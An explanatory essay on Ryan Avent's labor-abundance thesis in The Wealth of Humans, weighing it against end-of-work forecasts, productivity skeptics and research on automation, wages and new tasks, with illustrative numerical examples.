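# Ryan Avent's Labor-Abundance Thesis in The Wealth of Humans (2016)

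## The book and the puzzle it tried to solve

*The Wealth of Humans* (2016) is a book by the economics journalist Ryan Avent about how digital technology affects jobs and pay. Avent argues that the technology produces a glut of labor rather than mass joblessness, because most people who lose a job to it cannot afford to stop working. They crowd into low-paid jobs where each worker produces little, and their numbers hold wages down.

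A labor glut, or labor abundance, exists when there are so many willing workers, and machines that can do their work, that employers can fill jobs without raising pay. Avent's thesis differs from end-of-work predictions, in which automation leaves a large part of the population without jobs.

When *The Wealth of Humans* came out in 2016, Avent was a senior editor and economics columnist at The Economist, where he had covered the world economy since 2007. He has a master's degree in economic history from the London School of Economics, according to the school's notice for a talk on the book. He draws on that training more than once in his argument.

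St. Martin's Press published the American edition on September 20, 2016, with the subtitle *Work, Power, and Status in the Twenty-first Century*. Allen Lane, a Penguin imprint, published the British edition with the subtitle *Work and Its Absence in the Twenty-first Century*. "Absence" suits the argument badly, because Avent describes a present in which too many people are looking for work and most of them find it, but on poor terms. He does expect people to work less in the long run, so it is understandable that some readers took the book for another forecast of joblessness. Officer (2017), in *Book Review*, wrote that "what's mostly missing in this melancholy scenario is jobs." An interview with Avent by Kingsley (2016), *Too many people, not enough jobs*, promised advice on "preparing for the world without work."

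### Plenty of jobs, little growth

The book grew out of a puzzle that bothered many economists in the mid-2010s. Digital technology seemed to be advancing quickly. In *The third great wave*, his 2014 special report for The Economist, Avent recalled a 2005 book in which the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane described driving on a busy street as too complex for any computer. A few years later Google had a small fleet of driverless cars. Phones took dictation, and translation software was fast and getting better.

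But the economy did not appear to be booming. In *How Low-Paying Jobs and Weak Safety Nets Reduce Innovation and Productivity* (2017), Avent contrasted the mood with that of the late 1990s, when wages and productivity both rose sharply. Now employment was rising month after month in America and Britain, but growth in pay and productivity was dismal.

Labor productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Its growth rate is roughly the growth of output minus the growth of hours, so if output rises by 3% and hours by 2%, productivity rises by about 1%. In January 2017 the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's labor-data agency, compared the business cycle then under way with earlier ones. The figures are average yearly growth in percent for businesses outside farming.

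| Period | Output per hour | Output | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2001 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 2001–2007 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Late 2007 to late 2016 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Five years to late 2016 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Average postwar cycle | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The 1.1% figure overstates productivity growth for most of the period, because nearly half of the whole cycle's gain came in a single year, from late 2008 to late 2009, when firms cut hours even faster than output fell. Productivity grew very little after that. From the end of 2010 to the third quarter of 2016, Americans worked 11.5% more hours, but output per hour rose only 2.9%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual series shows productivity growth of 4.3% in 2002 and 0.3% in 2016.

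Pay was weak too. Hourly compensation, after inflation, rose by 0.7% a year over the cycle, against an earlier average of 1.7%.

The labor share, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, was also falling. The US series covers only businesses outside farming, about three-quarters of the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the U.S. labor share* shows the share slipping by about two percentage points over the second half of the 20th century, then dropping below 60% for the first time in 2005 and reaching a low of 56.0% at the end of 2011. The measure counts both a chief executive's salary and a cashier's wage as labor income, so it doesn't capture inequality among workers. Statisticians also have to guess how much of a self-employed person's income is pay and how much is profit, and one group of economists traced about a third of the measured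 decline to that guess. By the third quarter of 2016 the share had climbed back to 58.4%, which is somewhat at odds with the view that labor was growing ever more abundant in those years.

The puzzle was clearer in Britain. According to The Economist, average real wages (wages after inflation) grew by 1.5% a year in Britain and 1% in the United States between 1991 and 2012, more slowly than each country's economy. High inflation made British real wages fall sharply between 2007 and 2013. Employment still held up well, while productivity and total output did very badly.

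A version of this puzzle already existed in 1987, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that a supposed technological revolution had coincided everywhere with a slowdown in productivity growth. Economists named this the Solow paradox, and it had largely persisted since, except between 1996 and 2004.

### Those who expected the jobs to go

One group of writers believed the technology was as powerful as it appeared. They liked to cite *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation.

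Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, read official descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks in each, given enough data. They labeled each occupation 1 for yes or 0 for no, choosing only occupations about which they felt confident. They then took nine traits from a US government database, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to represent work that was hard to automate, namely handling objects in messy surroundings, creative work, and dealing with people. They trained a statistical classifier on the traits and labels of the 70 occupations and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They called any probability above 0.7 high risk. In 2010, high-risk occupations employed 47% of American workers, while 19% worked in medium-risk occupations and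 33% in low-risk ones.

As a check, they repeatedly hid half of the labels and had the classifier guess them from the rest. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels were therefore consistent, but they could still have been wrong. If the researchers were too optimistic about machines across the board, the classifier learned that optimism too.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, also complained that people had read an "employment apocalypse" into the 47% figure. They had estimated only what was technically possible over an unspecified number of years, not how many jobs firms would actually automate or how fast, and they had not tried to forecast which new jobs might appear. They had also treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Later studies that looked at individual workers produced far lower estimates,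 9% and 14%, though Osborne and Frey dispute the methods of both.

Their protest that the study "wasn't even a prediction" is a bit too strong. The 2013 paper does put the horizon at "perhaps a decade or two," and describes most transport and logistics workers as "likely to be substituted by computer capital." Still, the distinction between what a machine could do and what a firm will pay for is a real one, and Avent's argument depends on it. A job can be perfectly automatable and survive because the person doing it is cheap. (Penguin's blurb for his book ignored all this and announced that "a staggering 47%" of American employment was at risk within two to three decades.)

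Others went further than Frey and Osborne. Martin Ford, a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur, argued in *Rise of the Robots* (2015) that machines were moving into professional as well as routine work, that new industries would not hire enough people to replace the lost jobs, and that businesses would run short of customers as consumers lost their incomes. He wanted a guaranteed income. In the summer of 2015, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote a cover story for The Atlantic, "A World Without Work," which used Youngstown, Ohio, after its steel mills closed to show what a country might become if work grew scarce. Thompson treated this as a possibility worth preparing for and set no date.

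These writers had a ready explanation for flat wages but couldn't easily explain the employment figures. In May 2017, The Atlantic's *So, Where Are All Those Robots?* pointed to "strangely low investment and happily low joblessness" and asked how robots could be killing jobs when there was no sign of either the robots or the job losses.

### Those who wanted more robots

The skeptics based their case on statistics. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the best known of them. In *The turtle's progress* (2014), he noted that US output had grown by only 2.1% a year over four years in which unemployment fell from 10% to 6%. With so many people going back to work, output should have grown faster. He expected slow growth for another 25 to 40 years because of an aging population, stalled progress in education, inequality and government debt.

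Gordon disagreed with the optimists about how much current technology was worth, so that forecast did not depend on a new slowdown in technology. Marketplace's *What killed U.S. productivity?* (2017) summarized his view that new inventions cannot raise living standards as dramatically as those of a century earlier did. On this account, computers and phones are useful, but less transformative than electric power or the car.

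The journalist Matthew Yglesias gave his article *The automation myth* the subtitle "Robots aren't taking your jobs — and that's the problem." Duncan Weldon, a British economics writer whom Avent quotes at length, argued that if machines were replacing workers on a large scale, firms would be spending heavily on machines and output per worker would be rising fast. Instead, investment was falling and productivity had grown slowly for some 15 years. Weldon worried that "the robots aren't taking our jobs fast enough." Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* extract from his article shows that he also expected labor to become scarcer, the opposite of a glut, because fewer new workers would have to support a growing number of retired people.

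Weldon's test is a good one, and it follows almost directly from the definition of productivity. If a machine takes over someone's work and that person stops working, output stays the same, hours fall, and output per hour has to rise. Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, did not share Gordon's pessimism, but Kaletsky, in *Will our children really not know economic growth?*, quotes him asking how technology could displace huge numbers of workers without raising measured productivity, and admitting, "I do not have compelling answers." The economist Paul Krugman found it peculiar that people were worrying about robots taking jobs and about slow productivity growth at the same time. Corlett (2017) states the argument in its title, *'The rise of the robots' and 'productivity pessimism' can't both be right*.

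The skeptics also had to explain why technology they considered so weak seemed to be doing so much. In his 2014 report for The Economist, Avent tried to use the growth record against Gordon. American output per person grew by 2.7% a year from 1939 to 2000 but by only 0.9% from 2000 to 2013, just as the web and smartphones were spreading. Gordon would accept all of this, because slow growth is what one should expect if smartphones don't matter much. To answer him, Avent needed to explain why powerful technology might not show up in the growth figures.

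### From a savings glut to a labor glut

He had already found one while comparing Britain and America after the financial crisis. American output sank and then recovered to new highs, but employment fell steeply and came back slowly. In Britain, employment reached new highs while output stayed depressed. Real wages seemed to explain the difference, because inflation had pushed them down in Britain. Where workers became cheaper, firms employed more of them, and each produced less. Economists knew this mechanism well. Mainly Macro (2013), Oxford economist Simon Wren-Lewis's blog, had called it "entirely traditional" in discussing the same British figures.

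In early 2014 Avent took the idea much further in a long post on The Economist's website. Outside the Beltway's *The End of Work?* reprinted large parts of it, and its readers were arguing over it by that February. He argued that technology itself, not just an accident of inflation in Britain, was lowering wages. It pushed displaced workers into competition for low-skill jobs, which reduced pay in those jobs and made them less worthwhile to automate.

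Avent then connected this to a popular explanation for low interest rates. Ben Bernanke, who later ran the US Federal Reserve, had argued in 2005 that there was a "global savings glut," meaning that people and governments wanted to save more than firms wanted to invest. Avent argued that firms wanted to invest so little because cheap labor made potentially high-return investments uneconomical. He concluded that the savings glut "might well be thought of as a global labour glut," a line quoted in Asymptosis' *The Global Labor Glut*.

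The economist J. W. Mason had already objected to a similar claim in an earlier post by the blogger behind Asymptosis. Mason argued that everything is in excess supply in a recession, including machines and buildings, so idle workers alone don't prove that there is too much labor. This is a fair warning about evidence from those years, because a slump in spending leaves workers cheap and plentiful regardless of changes in technology.

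By October 2014 the idea was central to Avent's special report, in which he argued that new technologies, "by creating a labour glut," had trapped rich economies in "a cycle of self-limiting productivity growth." The book followed two years later. Avent told Kingsley that one of his main reasons for writing it was to reconcile the amazing digital advances that seemed to be happening with productivity numbers that were "just lousy." He acknowledged that statisticians might be missing some of the gains and that firms need time to learn how to use an invention, as they had with electricity, but he considered the glut the main explanation.

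Avent replied that Weldon's test assumes displaced workers no longer add to total hours worked, when most of them find other, less productive work. If so, high employment with weak pay and weak productivity is not evidence against rapid technological progress. Avent thought it was "what you'd expect to see" from such progress in a country where leaving the labor force means a life of poverty.

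## How displaced workers become a glut of labor instead of the unemployed

Avent's reply depends on what people do after they lose a job. In his account, displaced workers lose their jobs to automation, to workers abroad in global supply chains, or to more productive colleagues, as technology lets a skilled few do the work of many. These are his three sources of labor abundance.

Automation adds to the glut immediately by putting people back on the job market. Avent also describes a slower effect. As machines become able to do more of what people do, firms stop caring whether they use people or machines, and the two merge into "a single mass pool" of labor.

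Global supply chains also enlarged the labor pool. Avent told Social Europe in 2017 that technology had let countries like China and India take a bigger part in the world economy, which brought in hundreds of millions of workers. He illustrated the third source of abundant labor with his own trade, journalism, where the most skilled people now capture income that many more workers might once have shared.

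An employer can benefit from this without displacing anyone. Staff who ask for a raise are in a weak position if management could plausibly automate their work, move it abroad or reorganize it around fewer people.

Avent's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Digital technology displaces workers.
2. Most of those workers have ordinary skills, so they compete with many similar people for their next job.
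3. Safety nets are thin, so most of them have to keep looking for work.
4. Wages fall until employers hire them, or until some of them give up.

Avent's argument does not require the economy to run out of jobs. Its claim about safety nets matters most, because safety nets determine whether displacement leads to low pay or joblessness. What a person can live on without a job, which economists call the outside option, sets the lowest wage that person will accept. Someone with decent benefits, savings or a well-paid spouse can turn down a bad offer.

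### A robot that does 30% of the work

Avent argues that if someone unveiled a robot tomorrow that could do the work of 30% of the workforce, employment wouldn't fall by 30%. Some people would leave the workforce, but most would need the money, so they would apply for other jobs and push down the wages firms have to offer. Wages would keep falling until people gave up and lived on whatever their families have, or until it became worth hiring them for work that hardly anyone would have paid for before. His example is the fifth landscaper on a tech magnate's household staff. He also mentioned the third greeter at a Walmart to Kingsley, and said such jobs feel "a little bit like make-work."

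Avent gives no wage figures, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and firms will hire L of them at an hourly wage of 40 − 0.2L dollars. The wage falls as L rises because firms fill the most valuable jobs first, so each extra worker adds a little less to output than the one before. With all 100 at work, the last one adds $20 an hour, and everyone earns $20. Adding up all the workers' contributions gives total output of 40L − 0.1L², or $3,000 an hour, which is $30 per worker.

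Now robots arrive that do the work of 30 people. Firms are in the same position as if they had already hired 30 workers, so the wage they will pay to hire L people drops to 40 − 0.2(L + 30), or 34 − 0.2L. The result depends on what workers can live on without a job.

| Case | Hourly wage | People employed | Total output per hour | Output per worker | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
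| Before the robots | $20 | 100 | $3,000 | $30.00 | 67% |
| Everyone must work | $14 | 100 | $3,510 | $35.10 | 40% |
| Outside option of $18 | $18 | 80 | $3,190 | $39.90 | 45% |
| Wage stays at $20 | $20 | 70 | $3,000 | $42.90 | 47% |

Suppose the same robots arrive in two economies, each with 100 workers earning $20 an hour. In the first, everyone must work, so the robots cut pay by 30% and nobody loses a job for long. This resembles Avent's glut. In the second, a union contract or a minimum wage holds pay at $20, so 30 people end up without jobs and the other 70 earn what they did before. This resembles end-of-work predictions. With these particular numbers, workers as a group lose $600 an hour in both economies, but the glut spreads the loss over everyone, so the unemployment rate would not reveal it.

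The glut also hides much of the productivity gain. Output per worker rises by 43% if 30 people stop working, which is the kind of surge Weldon was looking for, but by only 17% if they all keep working.

Under the glut, workers produce an average of $35.10 each but earn $14, because the wage depends on what the last worker adds. Introducing an extract from Avent for Equitable Growth, the economist Brad DeLong wrote that nearly everyone's "marginal product" (what the economy would lose without them) is now far below their average product.

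The example leaves out the cost of building, powering and repairing the robots. It also leaves out any new demand for labor. The extra $510 an hour of output presumably goes to the robots' owners, who will spend part of it on things that people make. To get all 100 workers back to $20, new demand would have to add $6 to the wage that firms will pay at every level of employment. Much of the argument over Avent's thesis is about whether demand for labor rises by anything like that much.

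Another problem is that productivity still rises in the glut, while Avent set out to explain why its growth was so poor. The economist Noah Smith noticed the same gap in a more careful model that Paul Krugman built from Avent's argument, and discussed it in Noahpinion's *Robuts takin' jerbs* (2017). In the model, firms make a single good in two ways, one using a lot of machinery and the other a lot of people. If only the machine-heavy method improves, capital earns more there, so labor-heavy firms have to match that return or lose their capital. They sell the same good at the same price, so they cut wages to match it. Workers also shift into labor-heavy production, much as Avent says.

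But if the robots improve faster in this model, productivity across the whole economy grows faster too. Smith concluded that better robots alone could not slow productivity growth and wage growth at the same time. That would happen only if the technology that helps people compete with robots stopped improving. Avent instead argues that cheap workers discourage firms from installing the robots.

### The world without work comes later

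Avent expects a world without work eventually. He wrote about it in the Guardian around the time the book came out, and the piece that DeLong excerpted was titled "Welcome to a World without Work." The American Conservative's review of the book, *Our Workless Future*, describes the end point as a very rich society in which robots do nearly everything cheaply and only the most highly skilled people still have economically useful work.

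This is close to what Martin Ford and the other end-of-work writers predicted, so Avent disagrees with them largely about the coming decades. He told Social Europe that he expected governments to spend the next few decades trying to keep everyone in a job that paid enough, until technology perhaps made that unworkable.

The numerical example shows how one state could turn into the other. With everyone employed, each additional worker's worth of robots lowers the hourly wage by 20 cents. Robots that do the work of 75 people would lower it to $5, and robots that do the work of 100 would lower it to zero. Along the way, the wage falls below almost anyone's outside option, and people start to leave work. A more generous safety net makes them leave sooner. On this reading, automation produces a labor glut as long as wages are low enough for employers to keep hiring and workers are too poor to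 refuse the jobs.

In *Revenge of the robots*, an essay he wrote after the pandemic, Avent complained that people had often put his book in the "robots are taking our jobs" camp. "It wasn't," he insisted. He also allowed that if firms started deploying the technology widely, the automation alarmism of the 2010s could turn out to be "entirely justified."

### Who loses out

Avent assumes that displaced workers mostly have ordinary skills, which fits truck drivers and warehouse staff well enough, but where they live also limits their options. He told Social Europe that a truck driver who cannot retrain as a computer engineer might still become a plumber or an electrician, but that those jobs pay well only in thriving cities such as London or Frankfurt, where residents don't want enough new housing built. He pointed out that when manufacturing declined, far fewer people moved from shrinking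 places to growing ones than economists had expected. One town can therefore have a severe glut of labor while employers in another are short of workers.

The assumption fits generative AI less well. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* summarizes research on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers for short projects. The researchers compared freelancers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the first six to eight months, people doing copyediting, proofreading and similar work lost about 2% of their new monthly contracts and about 5% of their monthly earnings. Within an occupation, those with the best records lost the most. The researchers suspect that clients saw less reason to pay extra for a top freelancer once a weaker one with ChatGPT could do nearly as good a job.

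This is awkward for Avent, who thought in 2017 that journalists with scarce skills would be safe for another 30 or 40 years. But it also helps his thesis, because earnings fell by more than the number of contracts did. Freelancers often have no unemployment insurance and can lower their prices immediately, so one would expect lost demand to show up as lower pay. They may also have been getting smaller projects, which would look the same in these figures. And if skilled people are joining the pool too, there is more competition for the remaining work.

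### Is there only so much work?

Most economists reject any claim that there are too many workers as an example of the "lump of labor" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. In a passage from the book, reprinted in Angry Bear's *The Poverty of Fallasophy*, Avent admits that to say humanity has too many workers is "to defy a basic tenet of economics," and he explains the standard reasoning. When a machine replaces someone, the firm's owner saves money or its customers pay less. They spend the difference on something else, which creates jobs for the people the machine replaced.

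The objection has considerable historical support. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) points out that the American labor force and the number of jobs have grown together since 1948, apart from the ups and downs of the business cycle. The objection is still common. Fortune (2026) reported in May on an essay in which David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used it to call the idea of an "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy."

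When Kingsley put the objection to him, Avent replied that economists rule out lasting mass unemployment, and he wasn't predicting any. Markets are supposed to clear away underused labor "through workers accepting low wages," so he saw no contradiction between a glut and ordinary economics. This answers the usual charge. In the example, when the wage is free to fall, the total work done by people and robots rises from 100 workers' worth to 130. It stays at 100 only if the wage is stuck at $20. The fallacy, if it is one, fits the end-of-work forecast better than it fits Avent's.

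It is less convincing as a reply to the reasoning about spending. If people spend the savings from automation on things that other people make, demand for labor rises, and wages don't have to fall much, if at all. Early critics of the lump-of-labor fallacy already considered wages. Angry Bear's *Lump of Labor Day Special* quotes Dorning Rasbotham, who in 1780 rejected the view that workers whose tasks went to machines would lose their jobs "or suffer in their wages."

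According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), new technology should raise average wages if capital goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods and services. Competition among investors keeps the return on capital near its usual level, so when machines and buildings become cheaper, firms add more of them, and workers get much of the gain. Wages fall in the numerical example because it holds everything else fixed, so after the robots arrive, 130 workers' worth of labor has to share the buildings, equipment and managers that used to serve 100. Given time, investors can add more of those, and the wage should recover.

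It would be a mistake to treat that as settling the matter, since an average can rise while the pay of truck drivers falls.

Some kinds of wealth, such as land in thriving cities, are also hard to add to. According to The American Conservative's review, Avent thinks the owners of such land are among those who collect the gains from digital technology.

Avent also thinks wages now have to adjust more than they did in the past. He told Kingsley that governments once prepared workers for better jobs by introducing universal schooling and making college affordable, so workers didn't have to rely as much on accepting low pay. He doubts that rich countries can repeat this. According to the review, he notes in the book that completion rates have stalled at around 90% for high school and below 50% for college, and he argues that many of those who don't finish college lack the ability to.

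In an interview, Avent suggested cutting the working week from 40 hours to perhaps 30, then half apologized for sounding as if he were embracing the lump-of-labor fallacy. Tom Walker, who blogs as Sandwichman, responded on Angry Bear that "there is, of course, no such thing." He thought something was badly wrong with economics teaching if Avent felt "sacrilegious" for ignoring a charge with no theory or evidence behind it.

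Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, traces the phrase "lump of labor" to an 1891 article by David Schloss about workers who disliked being paid by the piece. Schloss said his point had nothing to do with the length of the working day, and he sympathized with the campaign for an eight-hour day. Other writers later used the phrase to argue against shorter hours. Walker found three economics dictionaries with an entry for the fallacy, and each explained the error differently. None showed that supporters of shorter hours believe in a fixed amount of work.

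Walker makes a good case that economists use the phrase lazily and apply it to people who never held the view. But his case doesn't settle whether spending creates enough new work at decent pay. On that question he mostly appeals to Keynes and the Great Depression, which are better evidence about slumps than about technology. Avent had no need to apologize, but he still needs to explain why demand for labor would fail to catch up.

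### Old tasks and new ones

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer a way to think about when it catches up and when it doesn't. Their *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) treats production as a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. This "displacement effect" always lowers the labor share of an industry's output, and it can reduce demand for workers even while it raises productivity. New tasks in which people have the advantage create a "reinstatement effect", which always raises both the labor share and the demand for labor.

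In these terms, Avent expects automation to displace workers faster than new tasks reinstate them. The American record gives him some support. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. But their framework doesn't imply that this pattern is permanent. The creation of new tasks could speed up again, and the same amount of automation would then harm workers much less.

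Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) later measured both effects in *Tasks At Work*. They sorted US workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the country, and followed the groups from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wage fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wage rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Together, automation and new tasks accounted for 67% to 84% of the change in wage differences between the groups.

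These estimates compare groups with one another, so they can't show whether automation lowered wages overall. They also leave out what Acemoglu and colleagues call ripple effects, in which people who lose tasks compete for other workers' tasks and lower those workers' pay as well. This is roughly the crowding Avent describes, and estimating it requires a separate model. Within the groups that automation hit directly, pay fell more than hours, as one would expect if most people couldn't afford to stop working. But hours also fell substantially, so many displaced workers worked less or not at all.

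## Why cheap labor slows automation, and what Avent proposed

Noah Smith pointed out that better robots should speed up productivity growth, so Avent has to explain why a glut of labor would slow it. His first reason is that low wages make it worthwhile to hire people for jobs that add little to output, and as those jobs multiply, they lower average productivity. His second is that low wages make firms less eager to buy labor-saving technology, so productivity grows more slowly within each industry.

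Avent's explanation of the poor productivity figures depends heavily on delayed automation, because the spread of low-value jobs can't account for them alone. In the numerical example, output per worker still rose by 17% despite that spread.

### From farmers to servants

Adair Turner, who chaired the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argued that low-value jobs could do more damage than this, given enough time. In *Capitalism in the age of robots* (2018), he imagines 100 farmers who grow 100 units of food. When their productivity doubles, 50 can grow the same amount and the other 50 need new work. If those 50 go into factories and produce as much as the remaining farmers, output per worker doubles, and the process can repeat.

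But the remaining farmers may own all the land and prefer to spend their gains on domestic servants. If a servant's work is worth one unit of food, total output rises from 100 to 150. When farm productivity doubles again, 25 farmers can feed everyone, 75 people are servants, and output reaches 175, a rise of only 17%. The next doubling adds 7%. Growth approaches zero even though farming keeps improving at the same rate. Turner took this idea from the economist William Baumol, who argued in 1967 that productivity growth depends as much on where workers go as on the industries they leave.

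Turner agrees with Avent that people keep working partly because they own so little. He suggests that if all 100 farmers owned land and gained equally, they might work less and do their own housework, and output per hour would soar. But his displaced workers aren't always poor, since some become well-paid artists. Others do what he calls zero-sum work, competing over income without adding to it. If 25 former farmers turn to crime and the other 25 join the police, nobody has any more to eat. Turner puts divorce lawyers, tax accountants and much of financial trading partly in this category.

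His evidence that this was happening is fairly thin. He cites cyclists delivering restaurant meals in London, and official American forecasts for 2014 to 2024 in which eight of the ten fastest-growing occupations paid far below the average wage. The forecasts don't show that displaced workers would fill those jobs. He also claims that faster technological progress will mean lower measured productivity growth, which is more than his example supports. In his example, faster progress on the farms would make the slowdown start earlier, but only because the economy would reach its maximum output sooner.

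Turner's mechanism works even if firms adopt every useful machine immediately. But it takes several rounds of automation to have much effect, and American productivity growth dropped within a few years, so Avent needs a faster mechanism.

### Warehouses and steam engines

Avent's favorite example is the warehouse. He told Kingsley that Amazon could automate all its warehouse jobs, but that doing so didn't make economic sense when people were lined up to work for $11 or $12 an hour. He said much the same to Social Europe about shops, which have little reason to automate their tills when cashiers are cheap. Amazon is a slightly awkward example, since Avent also told Kingsley that it had invested in Kiva and other robotics companies, so it was automating, though more slowly than it could have.

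Avent compares this with Britain during the Industrial Revolution. British workers were expensive compared with workers on the continent and with British energy, so firms had good reason to develop machines that saved labor and burned a lot of fuel. Later, the United States, with even more expensive workers and more plentiful resources, developed its own highly productive style of manufacturing. Avent concedes that these factors are not the whole explanation.

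Business owners first used James Watt's steam engine in the few places where labor was expensive and energy was cheap. Engineers improved it there, firms learned how to make money with it, and eventually it was good enough to use where wages were low. On this view, a firm that puts off automation because labor is cheap also puts off the learning that would make the next round of automation easier.

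Avent himself raises an obvious objection. The price of computing has fallen much further than wages have, so if the technology is so good, everyone should already have bought it. He answers that firms also need intangible capital, meaning the know-how, software and reorganization that make new machines profitable, and that this was always the expensive part, rather than the equipment.

Avent gives no costs, but an invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that automating a warehouse costs $12 million and replaces 100 workers. The robots cost $3 million, and the rest goes on redesigning the building, writing software and fixing mistakes. At $12 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, the workers cost $2.4 million a year, so the project pays for itself in five years. Halving the price of the robots only cuts that to almost four and a half years, while raising the wage to $20 cuts it to three.

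### Does automation stop itself?

In Avent's account, automation creates a glut of labor, the glut lowers wages, and low wages discourage automation. This seems circular. If firms aren't automating, where does the glut come from?

Some of the cheap labor comes from abroad, since Avent also counts workers in global supply chains. Automation at one firm can also make a different firm less likely to automate. If a bank replaces its clerks with software, some of them might apply for jobs at a warehouse, which then has less reason to buy robots.

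In the model in *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021), firms give a task to a machine when W/A is greater than P, where W is the wage, A is a worker's productivity relative to a machine's, and P is the cost of renting the machine. If automation in one industry lowers W, some tasks in other industries no longer meet this condition, and firms there keep their workers.

In the same model, however, automation lowers wages only if the machines are not much cheaper than the workers they replace. When the savings are large, the productivity gain raises demand for workers enough to push wages up, and automation in one industry can encourage it in others. This is uncomfortable for Avent, who expects digital technology to be as transformative as steam or electricity. He could reply that the savings are small for now because intangible capital is so expensive.

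If cheap labor stopped automation completely, machines would no longer displace anyone, and wages could recover until automation became profitable again. Suppose that in the earlier numerical example a robot costs $16 an hour for each worker it replaces. Firms would stop installing robots once the wage had fallen from $20 to $16, when robots were doing the work of 20 people instead of 30. Output per worker would then rise by 12% instead of 17%, which is slower growth but not stagnation. To get stagnation, Avent needs wages to be low for some other reason as well. For example, if competition from workers abroad had already pushed the wage down to $16, firms wouldn't install any of the robots.

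So the argument isn't really circular, but it explains only a delay in automation, because machines keep getting cheaper. When Social Europe's interviewer brought up reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn had replaced about 20,000 low-paid Chinese workers with robots, Avent agreed that people were in a "race to the bottom" they would eventually lose.

### What firms do when workers are scarce

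At the end of 1964, the US government ended the bracero program, which had brought Mexican workers to American farms for seasonal jobs. The change was close to an experiment on how cheap labor affects automation. It excluded almost half a million people and was meant to improve pay and employment for the farm workers who remained.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, measured how exposed each state was to the loss of these workers. They compared what happened with the predictions of a model in which farms couldn't change their technology or crops, so losing so many workers should have raised wages. The data did not fit this prediction and were consistent with no effect on wages or employment. In the working-paper version, they named two important reasons: farms adopted technologies that needed less labor, and they switched crops.

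This is good evidence for Avent's claim that cheap labor slows automation, since employers mechanized after the workers left. It also suggests that making workers scarce may not raise pay much, because mechanization seems to have offset most or all of the gain.

Acemoglu and Restrepo mention two other similar findings. Ethan Lewis, one of the bracero researchers, found that metal and equipment plants adopted more automation in American cities that received fewer low-skill immigrants in the 1980s. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri used a model of American farming to argue that stagnant wages slowed the spread of the tractor before 1940, nearly the same argument Avent makes about warehouses.

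Acemoglu and Restrepo's own evidence is about aging. Factory work is physical, and people aged 55 or younger do most of it, so an aging country should run short of factory workers and have more reason to buy robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. They measured aging as the change between 1990 and 2025, partly forecast, in the ratio of people aged 56 or older to people aged 21 to 55.

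When that ratio rose by an extra 10 percentage points, a country added about 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers. The average increase over the period was about 3. Aging alone accounted for roughly 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. If the United States had aged as fast as Germany, the gap between them would have been about half as large.

Countries that age quickly might differ in other ways, or migrants might move in response to technology. To address the migration problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted aging from birth rates between 1950 and 1985, which later robots could not have influenced, and got similar results. In the industries best suited to automation, aging was also associated with higher labor productivity and a lower labor share.

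All this makes delayed automation quite believable in factories, but less so in shops and offices. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied industrial machinery, and they found no similar effect of aging on the use of computers, which make up most of the digital revolution. The American workforce was also aging in the 2010s, though more slowly than Germany's. That should have pushed firms toward more automation just when productivity growth was weak.

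### The employment trilemma

Avent doubts that new industries will create enough well-paid jobs for displaced workers. His employment trilemma is the claim that new kinds of work can have at most two of three features: high productivity and pay, resistance to automation, and room for many workers.

A summary of the book on Armando Fox's website gives Avent's example of solar panels. Better factories made the panels cheap, which created a large market for installers, whose work is hard to automate. But labor is now most of what the customer pays for, and this limits the installers' wages. A 10% raise adds 7% to the price when labor is 70% of the bill, but only 2% when labor is 20%.

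Care work also resists automation and employs many people. As technology takes over other parts of medicine, the remaining jobs increasingly require a good bedside manner and a willingness to do unpleasant tasks, but little formal skill, so they tend to pay badly. Avent acknowledged to Bedell in *After work* (2017) that care and education had provided most of the new jobs in recent decades. He thought moving into such work was a lot to ask of a 40-year-old man who had expected to work in a factory, and he worried about what these labor-intensive services would cost governments.

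Artisanal work can pay well because people who buy craft beer or theater tickets are paying for human work, so a machine is no substitute. But few people can afford much of it. Henry Ford's car factories combined high productivity, high pay and jobs for many workers by breaking the work into simple steps, which later made it easier to automate.

There are reasons to expect the trilemma to hold, at least roughly. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that when machines take over the simple tasks in an occupation, the remaining work requires more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their pay rises. When machines take over the expert tasks, more people qualify and pay tends to fall. Good pay and easy entry therefore conflict. But demand for a service can grow fast enough to raise both pay and employment, and the trilemma doesn't rule that out.

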